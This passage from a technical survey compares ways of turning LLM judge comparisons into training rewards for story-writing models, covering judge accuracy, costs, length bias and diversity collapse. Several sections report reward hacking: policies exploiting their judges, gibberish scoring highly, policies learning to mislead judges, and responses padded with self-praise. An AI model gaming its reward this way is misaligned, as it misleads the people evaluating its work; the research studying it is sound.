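Without the repair, these three stories would have produced no update. The repair gives A and C large, opposite advantages, even though the judge preferred C to A by 3 votes to 2 in their direct comparison. This is reasonable if that third result was a mistake, but if the stories have different strengths, the repair replaces a fair tie with a strong training signal.

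How common cycles are depends partly on how reliable the judge is. If three responses have a true order and each verdict independently matches it with probability $q$, the chance of a cycle is

$$q^2(1-q)+q(1-q)^2=q(1-q)$$

This gives a cycle rate of 25% for a judge that guesses, 21% for one that is right 70% of the time and 9% for one that is right 90% of the time. A group of 16 responses contains 560 different sets of three, so even the 90% judge would produce about 50 cycles. Real judges may differ from these calculated rates because their mistakes aren't independent. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, however often it is wrong.

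A developer who already compares every pair can measure the rate without any more judging. If response $i$ has $w_i$ wins in a group of $m$, the number of cycles of three is

$$\binom{m}{3}-\sum_i\frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}$$

Four responses with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins give $4-(3+1+0+0)=0$. Three responses with one win each give $1-0=1$.

Without voting and repair, RRC's reward is the number of comparisons a response wins, whereas the all-pairs win rate is the share it wins. This difference doesn't change GRPO's advantages. RRC's second version replaces most of the comparisons within the group with comparisons against a few anchor responses written by a reference policy. Wang and colleagues report that adding anchors and giving the judge more compute each improve the trained policy.

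The paper is confusing about how many comparisons it takes to rank $m$ responses against each other. It gives a figure of around $m\log m$ but also calls the number quadratic, which is what counting wins over every pair requires. Sorting 16 responses could take about $16\times4=64$ comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair, but it would skip some pairs and miss the cycles that the repair is meant to fix. Ranking 16 responses against four anchors also takes 64 comparisons, so anchors need fewer comparisons than sorting only if there are fewer than four of them.

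Wang and colleagues found that replacing rewards based on verdict probabilities with RRC raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, both benchmarks of open-ended chat. The score also rose from 52.9% to 57.3% on MMLU-Redux, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But the probability method makes one comparison per response and RRC usually makes several, so part of the improvement may come from the extra comparisons rather than from ranking.

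### Training on pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the conversion to a reward, because its loss takes a winning and a losing response as they are. In online DPO, both responses come from the current policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use it to train story writers as follows:

1. Sample two stories for each of 192 prompts.
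2. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders.
3. Count a verdict for one story as +1 and for the other as −1, and discard the pair if the two verdicts cancel out.
4. Update the policy on the remaining pairs, then sample new stories from the updated policy.

For a winning story $y^+$ and a losing story $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

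where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy. Each fraction measures how much more probable a story has become since that copy was made. The loss is the same one that trains a scalar reward model, except that the change in a story's log probability, multiplied by $\beta$, takes the place of its score. Minimizing it makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.

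At the start, the policy and the copy are identical, so both scores are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Raychev and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.02. At that value, the difference in brackets has to reach 100 for the winner to lead by 2 points. If the two stories are 1,000 tokens each, that is an average change in log probability of only 0.05 per token.

The size of each update depends on what the policy has already learned. The loss scales the update by $\sigma$ of the loser's score minus the winner's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the winner leads by 2, and 0.88 when the loser leads by 2. GRPO with a group of two gives the winner +1 and the loser −1 regardless of the scores.

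When each pair is judged in both orders, most position bias causes pairs to be discarded. Close pairs are probably discarded most often, so the policy learns mainly from pairs with clear differences. However, when the training program can't read one of the two verdicts, it counts that verdict as zero and the other alone decides the pair, so position bias can still affect the result. Raychev and colleagues also point out that discarding pairs changes which ones are used in the update.

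### The cost of judging

The table gives the number of judge calls for 16 responses to one prompt.

| Method | One order | Both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, with the responses in eight pairs | 8 | 16 |
| Random member of the group | 15 | 30 |
| One knockout tournament without seeding | 15 | 30 |
| Fixed reference from outside the group | 16 | 32 |
| Seeded knockout, as in ArenaRL | 30 | 60 |
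| Four anchors | 64 | 128 |
| Every pair | 120 | 240 |

Voting multiplies these figures. Five votes on every pair in both orders would take 1,200 calls for a single prompt. The total also grows with the number of prompts. StepFun samples eight responses to each of 512 prompts before an update. Comparing each response with a fixed reference takes 4,096 calls, while comparing every pair would take 14,336.

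Some of these costs are modest. Lei and colleagues paid about $54 in judge fees per training run, because they used one call per response and a small set of prompts. Preparing the data and references cost about $609, but a developer can reuse both in later runs.

Call counts don't predict training time well. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, scoring each report alone took 8 calls per prompt and an average of 11.5 hours for the first pass, while one tournament took 7 calls and 59.7 hours. Running four tournaments instead of one added 21 calls per prompt but only 13.4 hours. Comparing every pair took 28 calls, the same as four tournaments, but 15.5 hours more. The number of calls therefore can't explain most of the difference in time between scoring reports alone and running a tournament. Each comparison has to process two long reports, and each tournament round has to wait for the one before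 it, but the reports may also have grown longer under the tournament reward.

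## Judge accuracy and the quality of the trained model

Every way of turning comparisons into a reward depends on the judge's verdicts, so a developer needs to test the judge before training a policy with it. The usual test measures the judge's accuracy on pairs of responses that people have already compared. It takes few resources, and a developer can repeat it on the same pairs for every candidate judge.

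A developer wants to know whether a policy trained with the judge will write better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy trained with it. The gap can be wide enough that the less accurate of two judges produces the better policy.

### Accuracy on pairs of stories

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench to test whether judges can recognize good writing when neither response contains an obvious mistake. They collected responses from 20 language models and removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response and the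 scores differed by at least one point. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

The paper's main accuracy figures are 52.7% for scalar reward models, 53.9% for untrained language models and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict. The first two are averages, but the third is the best result of a single model. The table compares the percentage accuracy of all three groups on the same basis. The 64.6% average is calculated from the published scores.

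| Type of judge | Models | Average | Best on English | Best on Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Language models with no training as judges | 14 | 53.9 | 68.7 | 62.7 |
| Generative reward models that reason first | 3 | 64.6 | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The model that reached 81.8% is RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Another 7B model in the series, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, also reasons first but scores only 56.8% on English and 50.3% on Chinese, so reasoning alone can't explain the high score. Among the untrained judges, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy.

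The scalar average is also unreliable. One of the four models, AceMath-7B, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning. Its English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error in the table.

The paper also emphasizes how much accuracy varies between genres. AceMath-7B scores 61.5% on Chinese role-play and 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores on Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre has about 11 pairs and that 18.2% means two right answers. A judge guessing at random would get at most two or at least nine of 11 pairs right about 7% of the time, so a few extreme scores are unsurprising among 21 models.

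*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its pairs from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. A story is labelled as preferred if it got more votes than the other by a wide enough margin and was posted later, so that it didn't win just by having more time to collect votes. The UniCreative paper's two descriptions, expert annotation and agreement with AI judges, don't fit these labels. LitBench also balances the pairs by length, and has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

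A scalar reward model trained on these pairs matched the votes 78% of the time, and an answer-only judge did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without such training, reached 73%. A judge trained to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4.1 reached only 72%. Scalar models can evidently judge fiction reasonably well when trained on it, so the low scores of scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench are probably due partly to those models' training data.

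The scalar model did much worse on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then had crowd workers compare the stories the scalar model ranked best and worst for each prompt. The workers preferred the story it ranked best 56.4% of the time, though pairs from opposite ends of the ranking should have been easy. Individual readers disagree more than vote totals do, so 56.4% and 78% aren't directly comparable, but the result is weak support for the paper's claim that the model generalizes to machine-written stories. On five other writing benchmarks, mostly of edited machine-written drafts, the scalar model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%.

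This matters because the judge will also evaluate a language model's stories during training, and those stories will change as the policy learns.

### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

Suppose a judge always prefers a story with a dream sequence to one without. When both stories or neither have one, it picks the better story. Suppose also that dream sequences make no difference to quality, so this bias leads to the wrong winner half the time. If a share $s$ of all stories contain a dream sequence, a random pair has exactly one with probability $2s(1-s)$, and the judge's accuracy is

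$$1-s(1-s)$$

If 5% of the stories in the test set contain a dream sequence, the judge scores 95%. A second judge that makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs scores 90%. A developer who looks only at accuracy will choose the first.

During training, however, the first judge rewards the dream sequence every time only one of two stories has it, so the policy learns to write more of them. When half the stories have one, the judge's accuracy falls to 75%. When 95% have one, its accuracy is back to the initial 95%, because both stories in most pairs now have one. Comparing the judge's accuracy at these two points would therefore not show how much the stories have changed. The second judge's mistakes don't favour any feature, so they mainly add noise.

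Raychev and colleagues make a related point about online DPO, which trains directly on pairs. If $\Delta$ is the difference in brackets in the DPO loss, with the better story treated as the winner, then reversing the verdict changes the gradient of the loss by

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\nabla\Delta$$

How a comparison changes the policy depends on the two stories being compared. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore move the policy in different directions if they misjudge different pairs.

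Accuracy is a better guide to performance when the policy doesn't change. In best-of-N sampling, an unchanged policy writes N responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its general accuracy benchmark predict best-of-N performance well. For reinforcement learning, the paper describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient, since the result also depends on the training setup.

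The choice of test pairs matters too. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers used GRPO to train policies with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on CARE, a cultural awareness benchmark that the same researchers built, accounted for more than 60%. A developer training a model to write stories should therefore test the judge on stories, although the evidence for CARE would be stronger if it came from researchers who hadn't built it.

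Even pairs that suit the task may not show why a judge chose correctly. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. They trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

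The two judges differed more in their reasoning. For each pair, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation of the label, then checked whether the judge had identified the same decisive difference. On the benchmark HelpSteer3, the reasoning failed this check in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. In one example, a user is upset after a bad presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the comforting response but gives that response's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with a judge that values lists can earn reward by adding lists without being any more comforting.

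Two judges are too few to establish that bad reasoning caused the collapse, and Gemini may sometimes have missed a good reason for a judge's verdict. But the example shows how a correct verdict on a fixed pair can depend on a feature that would be bad to reinforce.

### A less accurate judge and a better writer

Jia and colleagues trained writing models separately with their comparative judge and with a scalar reward model that had learned from roughly twenty times as many preference pairs. The table gives the accuracy of each on new pairs, in percent, and the scores of the policies trained with each from Qwen3-32B-Base.

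| Reward model | Accuracy on creative writing | Accuracy on everyday writing | Policy's score on Alibaba's own test | Policy's score on WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 64.7 | 62.8 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Comparative | 57.5 | 54.8 | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| None (before training) | | | 1.23 | 6.89 |

The scalar model was clearly the more accurate judge, but the policy trained with the comparative judge scored higher for writing on Alibaba's test. On WritingBench, the scalar-trained policy scored higher. Jia and colleagues attribute the WritingBench result to reward hacking. The scalar-trained policy's responses had turned into largely unreadable gibberish early in training, yet WritingBench scored it above Qwen3-32B-Instruct, the ordinary post-trained version of the same model. WritingBench uses a language model as its judge, so it can fail in the same way as a training reward.

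Alibaba's test also has a weakness, because its scores come from a second scalar reward model, trained on human annotations of earlier responses to the test's 211 prompts. The paper describes a strong correlation between these scores and human judgments but gives no figure.

The difference was smaller when training started from a model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned for writing. The comparative judge's policy scored 3.93, against 3.69 for the scalar model's. Human evaluators compared the two policies 166 times, preferring the comparative judge's policy 28 times and the scalar model's 18 times, with 120 ties. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The comparative judge's policy also beat the fine-tuned model it started from by 47 to 13. The human comparisons are therefore strong evidence that training with the comparative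 judge improved the writing, but only weak evidence that this judge was a better choice than the scalar model.

The training algorithm differed too (BRPO for the comparative judge, GRPO for the scalar model), so the judge may not account for all of the improvement. Alibaba could have checked this by also using the scalar model in BRPO, counting the higher-scoring response as the winner of each comparison.

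### Thinking judges that trained lower-rated policies

Raychev and colleagues kept the algorithm the same and varied the judges. Instead of human readers, they used a gold evaluator, a model that serves as the experiment's standard of quality. To build it, they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 LitBench pairs to give a verdict without written reasoning. It matched the votes on 79% of pairs held back for testing.

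The gold evaluator then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs of Reddit stories, and Raychev and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 judges on the new labels. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the verdicts. The thinking judges developed their own reasoning through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict. A bonus for being right in both orders of the stories had almost no effect because GRPO's normalization cancelled it. At all five sizes, the thinking judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judge. The accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge rose from 60.0% to 83.2% during training.

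They then used the judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, and the gold evaluator compared stories from saved versions of every policy. These comparisons gave Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The table shows the lead of the policy trained with the answer-only judge over the one trained with the thinking judge, using the highest-rated version of each. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

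| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7 | 4 | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.6 | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.7 | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4 | 8 | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4 | 14 | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8 | 4 | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

Answer-only judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of the eight settings, even though they were less accurate. The intervals exclude zero in five settings, but they cover only uncertainty in the comparisons, not how much the ratings would change if the training were repeated. Four of the settings use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in one judge could affect half the results.

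Policies trained with thinking judges fell an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the thinking judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the opposite trends strongly suggest that the policy was learning to exploit its judge.

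Training a judge for longer can also make it a worse source of rewards, even as its accuracy improves. One thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the stronger policy. Larger judges tended to train stronger policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

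These results depend on the gold evaluator's preferences. As a check, Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct to compare stories from the best version of each policy in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons where the judges had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 where they had 14 billion. The combined result, 42 of 80, is inconclusive, with an interval from 42% to 63%.

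The check still gives some evidence about the size of the advantage. The gold evaluator's ratings imply that answer-only would win about 60 of the 80 comparisons, which is well outside the interval. Either much of the lead reflects preferences peculiar to the gold evaluator, or the second judge's verdicts were noisier. The second judge also wasn't very independent, since it belongs to the same Qwen3 family. It gave verdicts without reasoning and saw each pair in only one order.

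### Thinking judges that trained higher-rated policies

Seven months earlier, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale had reached what looks like the opposite result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before giving a verdict and labelled responses to a wide range of instructions, not just story prompts. In most experiments, the judge gave a pointwise score from 0 to 9.

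The answer-only judges learned from the gold evaluator's scores alone. The thinking judges first learned to imitate its written reasoning, a step called distillation, and then trained with GRPO. Both types of judge eventually gave the policies trained against them nearly the maximum score. With answer-only judges, the gold evaluator's rating of the policies rose at first and then fell. Larger answer-only judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With distilled thinking judges, this rating kept rising.

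A judge's agreement with the gold evaluator poorly predicted which of these outcomes would happen. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies according to the gold evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Answer-only, 14 billion, with rubrics from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
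| Thinking, 4 billion, without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Thinking, 8 billion, without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Thinking, 4 billion, with distillation | 85.9 | High ratings |
| Thinking, 8 billion, with distillation | 89.3 | High ratings |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge failed, while those trained with a distilled judge succeeded, even though that judge's agreement was almost four points lower. Distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's agreement by less than a point but completely changed the result.

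Liu and colleagues also tested two comparative judges built on Qwen3-8B, using one policy model, Llama 3.1 8B. The thinking judge matched the gold evaluator on 94.8% of pairs and the answer-only judge on 90.0%. Each response's reward was its win rate against the rest of its group. The average win rate in a group is always 0.5 (the paper gives it as zero), so the researchers couldn't use it to track progress and compared the policy with GPT-4o instead. As with pointwise scores, the gold evaluator rated the thinking judge's policy highly, while the policy trained with the answer-only judge showed severe reward hacking. Comparing every pair made training take about six times as long as pointwise scoring on the same hardware, so they didn't run larger experiments.

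The policy trained with the thinking judge also won 90.8% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. That is suspiciously high for an 8-billion-parameter model, since OpenAI's o3 won 92.4%. When Liu and colleagues read responses from the high-scoring policies, they found that the policies had learned to mislead judges.

The high ratings show that responses rated highly by a distilled judge were also rated highly by the gold evaluator, whether or not they were good. The ratings are therefore no evidence that thinking judges train better writers. The distilled judge may have learned the gold evaluator's weaknesses along with its standards.

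### Reconciling the two studies

The studies differ in ways that could explain the contradiction.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | Reasons before its verdict | Gives only its verdict |
| Training of thinking judges | Imitate the gold evaluator's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO, with a reward for the right verdict |
| Judge's output | Mostly pointwise scores | Comparisons |
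| Tasks | General instructions | Stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Judges that trained higher-rated policies | Thinking | Answer-only, in seven of eight settings |

These results may be compatible if a thinking judge trains a highly rated policy only when it has learned the gold evaluator's own reasoning. The thinking judges in the story experiments could not have learned that reasoning, because their gold evaluator didn't write any. They had to develop their own reasoning that led to the right verdicts on Reddit stories, which may fail on a policy's stories.

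Liu and colleagues' results support this. Without distillation, their thinking judges had much the same training as the judges in the story experiments. Policies trained with these thinking judges hacked the reward, as did policies trained with answer-only judges.

The *R-Align* experiments also support this, and they don't depend on either gold evaluator. Lai and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen3-14B. One was rewarded for the right verdict, and the other only when the verdict was right and the reasoning matched the reference explanation. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were close, at 75.5% and 76.3%. But rewarding the verdict alone raised the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasoning from 40.0% to 46.9%, while rewarding both lowered it to 29.2%. Policies trained with judges rewarded for both did better on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks.

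This explains why thinking judges might lose their advantage, but not why answer-only judges would beat them. The other difference, the answer-only gold evaluator, could explain that. Answer-only judges trained on its labels resemble it in format and training method and come from the same model family, so they may share more of its preferences on unfamiliar stories. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this hypothesis but don't test it. The second judge's 42 out of 80 is consistent with it, since the advantage shrank under a different evaluator, though that judge was also answer-only.

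Other explanations are possible. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with thinking judges began to improve rapidly only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, while the main story experiments ended at about 460. The steps aren't the same size, but a longer run might have changed the ranking. The amount of reasoning may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that judges distilled from shorter reasoning trained weaker policies and were also less accurate.

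A direct test would repeat the story experiments with a gold evaluator that reasons. Some thinking judges would be trained on its reasoning and others only on its verdicts. The gold evaluator and an answer-only evaluator would then both rate the policies trained with these judges. If the reconciliation is right, policies whose judges learned the reasoning should score highest under the reasoning evaluator, and their lead should shrink or reverse under the answer-only one. Human readers would still have to judge which policy wrote the better stories.

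Until someone runs that test, neither study is a good reason to prefer thinking judges or answer-only judges in general. The safer conclusion is that developers should choose a judge by how well the policies trained with it perform.

### A testing procedure

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad judges, because a judge that does no better than chance on relevant pairs is unlikely to train anything well. The rest of the test has to involve a policy:

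1. Measure each judge's accuracy on labelled pairs that resemble the task. Show every pair in both orders, and count it as correct only if the judge is right both times.
2. Train a small policy with each judge that passes, using the same algorithm, prompts and number of updates. Save versions of the policy along the way.
3. Every so often, have the current version and the starting version answer the same new prompts.
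4. Ask the training judge and a judge from another model family to compare the two sets of responses, again in both orders.
5. Give a random sample of the pairs to human readers, without telling them which version wrote which response.

The third step compares different versions because a shared habit is invisible within one version. In the dream-sequence example, the judge's accuracy recovered once nearly every story had a dream, but a reader who compared those stories with earlier ones would notice the change at once.

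If the current version keeps gaining against the starting version according to the training judge but not the other judge, the policy is probably exploiting its reward. The developer should go back to a version from before the judges diverged and check that it is better using prompts that weren't used to choose it, since the highest of many noisy ratings is usually too high.

A judge from another model family can catch preferences shared within one family, but some weaknesses extend across families. Liu and colleagues trained policies with Qwen3 judges, and GPT-4.1 also gave those policies high scores. (The test wasn't fully independent, because GPT-4.1 and the gold evaluator both come from OpenAI.) Agreement between two judges therefore can't replace the last step.

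Human evaluation needs a fairly large number of comparisons. With 80 comparisons, excluding ties, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 11 points either way, and it takes about 400 to reduce it to 5. If 72% of comparisons end in a tie, as in the Alibaba evaluation of the two reward models' policies, a developer would need more than 1,400 comparisons to get 400 that don't. Small differences between judges may not justify collecting that many, but reading twenty of a policy's responses is often enough to see that it has started to exploit its judge.

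## Length, self-praise and sameness under comparative rewards

Late in training, a policy's responses often grow long, end by explaining how well they meet the request, and resemble one another. These traits can win comparisons without improving the writing. A comparative judge may give extra reward to a longer or more flattering version of a right answer. A consistency reward model does not, although it has false positives that a policy can exploit.

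### Length and self-praise

Jia and colleagues measured length and self-praise in their writing models' outputs on an internal set of creative-writing prompts. They use "explanation" to mean text that the policy appends to a piece to justify or praise it. The paper gives no unit for the lengths.

| Policy | Mean response length | Mean explanation length | Explanation as a share of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
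| Trained with the scalar reward model | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Trained with the comparative judge | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Fine-tuned for writing, no reinforcement learning | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The scalar-trained policy's responses are 580 units longer. If the response lengths include the explanations, self-praise accounts for 359 of those units, and the remaining text is still about 18% longer.

It isn't clear that comparison caused the difference in length, because the two runs also used different algorithms and different training data for the judges. The comparative judge wrote a critique before scoring, which gave it a chance to identify padding as a fault, but a judge of single responses could do the same. Some of the scalar-trained policy's extra length may also come from its collapse into gibberish.

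Comparison alone doesn't remove a preference for length. If a judge tends to pick the longer of two equally good stories, the longest story in a group tends to win. This remains true as the whole group gets longer, so the pressure to write longer stories continues. A fixed reference might eventually weaken that pressure, because once every story is far longer than the reference, a little more length may not change the verdict.

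Testing the judges directly would take less compute than retraining. A developer could append a paragraph of self-praise to one finished story in each pair and count how often each judge's verdict changes in that story's favour.

The training algorithm can also lengthen responses, even if the judge doesn't favor long ones. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response. A losing response with an advantage of −1 gets −0.002 per token if it has 500 tokens, but only −0.0005 if it has 2,000, so training discourages long losing responses less than short ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this bias by averaging over all tokens together.

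### Correcting a preference for length

Length bias is an old problem in scalar reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against their lengths and found a strong correlation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three corrections: dividing the reward by length, training the reward model to ignore length, and removing the effect of length afterwards by regression.

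Dividing by length is risky because scores can be negative. If two bad responses both score −2, a 100-word response gets −0.02 and a 400-word response gets −0.005, so the longer one ranks higher. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead estimates how much of the difference between two scores comes from length and subtracts that part. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model itself. A second model is trained to predict the reward from length alone, and the reward model is trained to match human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps.

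A developer could adapt the subtraction to a comparative judge by estimating from its verdicts how a difference in length affects the odds of winning. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.2 to the log-odds. A story that is 300 words longer than an equally good rival then wins about 65% of the time, and subtracting 0.6 from its log-odds brings that back to 50%. But extra length is sometimes useful, and if the longer responses in the data were actually better, the correction would wrongly penalize them.

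MiniMax tried to remove length bias from its generative judges before training the policy. It varied the length, source and quality of the judges' training responses, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture. According to *MiniMax-M1*, these measures frequently failed to prevent the bias once reinforcement learning began. This is plausible, because a fixed test contains only the kinds of long response that its designers thought of, while the policy keeps producing new ones.

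MiniMax therefore monitors length during training. If responses get longer and earn more reward without gains in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrates the judge immediately. It also clips and normalizes rewards to limit the influence of extreme scores. MiniMax's report doesn't define the metrics, describe the recalibration or give any results, so it is better evidence that the problem recurs than that this solution works. The approach is also harder to apply to fiction, where measuring "task success" requires another judge or human readers.

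### One opening line for 94% of stories

Raychev and colleagues checked stored stories from two of their settings for repetition. In one setting, the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, and 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy opened with the same line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the policy trained with the thinking judge, though style converged under both types of judge. The gold evaluator had still rated the answer-only judge's policy 135 points higher.

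A comparative judge is poorly suited to detecting this because its input is two stories written for one prompt, without the stories for hundreds of other prompts that begin the same way. A line that both stories share can't decide the verdict, as with the dream sequences in the earlier example, and here both would share it in about 88% of pairs.

A policy may also lose much of its variety before a judge scores anything. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that studies of creative writing usually compare a base model with one finished model, which doesn't show which stage of post-training caused the change. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured each stage separately in the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. For stories,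 the number fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the two main finished versions. The finished versions still won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitating example responses | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
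|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% |

The Think model lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate reasoning and answers from just two teacher models. Other versions skipped imitation and DPO and kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories. However, their stories beat the base model's in only about half of comparisons, because nothing in their training had rewarded good stories. Before attributing sameness to a comparative judge, a developer should therefore measure the diversity of the policy that training started from.

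### Why the majority's favourite takes over

Even a judge that reflects readers' preferences perfectly can narrow the range of what a policy writes. Suppose the policy writes equally good stories in three styles. Half of readers prefer comic stories, 30% melancholy ones and 20% eerie ones, and readers choose at random when neither story is in their favourite style. Comic stories then beat melancholy ones 60% of the time and eerie ones 65% of the time, while melancholy stories beat eerie ones 55% of the time.

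If the judge reproduces these percentages and the reward is the average win rate, comic stories lead melancholy ones by 10 points and eerie ones by 15, whatever mix of styles the policy writes. Without some opposing pressure, the policy therefore ends up writing only comic stories. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically for several training methods, including GRPO and DPO, and relates it to evolutionary models in which the fittest type takes over a population.

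A penalty for drifting from the starting policy can preserve some variety. Suppose the styles start with equal shares, and training maximizes the win rate minus $\beta$ times the drift (measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). The final share of style $k$ is then

$$p_k\propto e^{w_k/\beta}$$

where $w_k$ is its win rate. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy settles at 63% comic, 23% melancholy and 14% eerie. With $\beta=0.02$, about 99% of its stories are comic.

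Whether this narrowing is a loss depends on how people use the model. The table shows the share of readers who get at least one story in their favourite style.

| Stories per reader | Policy writes only comic stories | Policy writes the styles in proportions 50/30/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 50% | 81% |

The majority's favourite is the best guess when someone asks for a single story, but a varied policy is better when they want several drafts, as writers often do.

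### Rewarding variety as well as quality

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, changed DPO to give more weight to pairs with unusual winners. They measure how far each story lies from the others written for the same prompt, rescale these distances so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1, and multiply each pair's loss by the winner's rescaled distance. If four stories have distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29, so pairs won by the most typical story have no effect on training.

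Five of the paper's authors compared the resulting policy with one trained by ordinary DPO, without knowing which was which. For each of 50 prompts, they read summaries of four stories from each policy. They judged the new policy's set more diverse in 62% of cases and the ordinary DPO policy's set more diverse in 26%, though their agreement about diversity was only slightly better than chance. They judged the best story to be in the new policy's set in 50% of cases and in the ordinary DPO policy's set in 34%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

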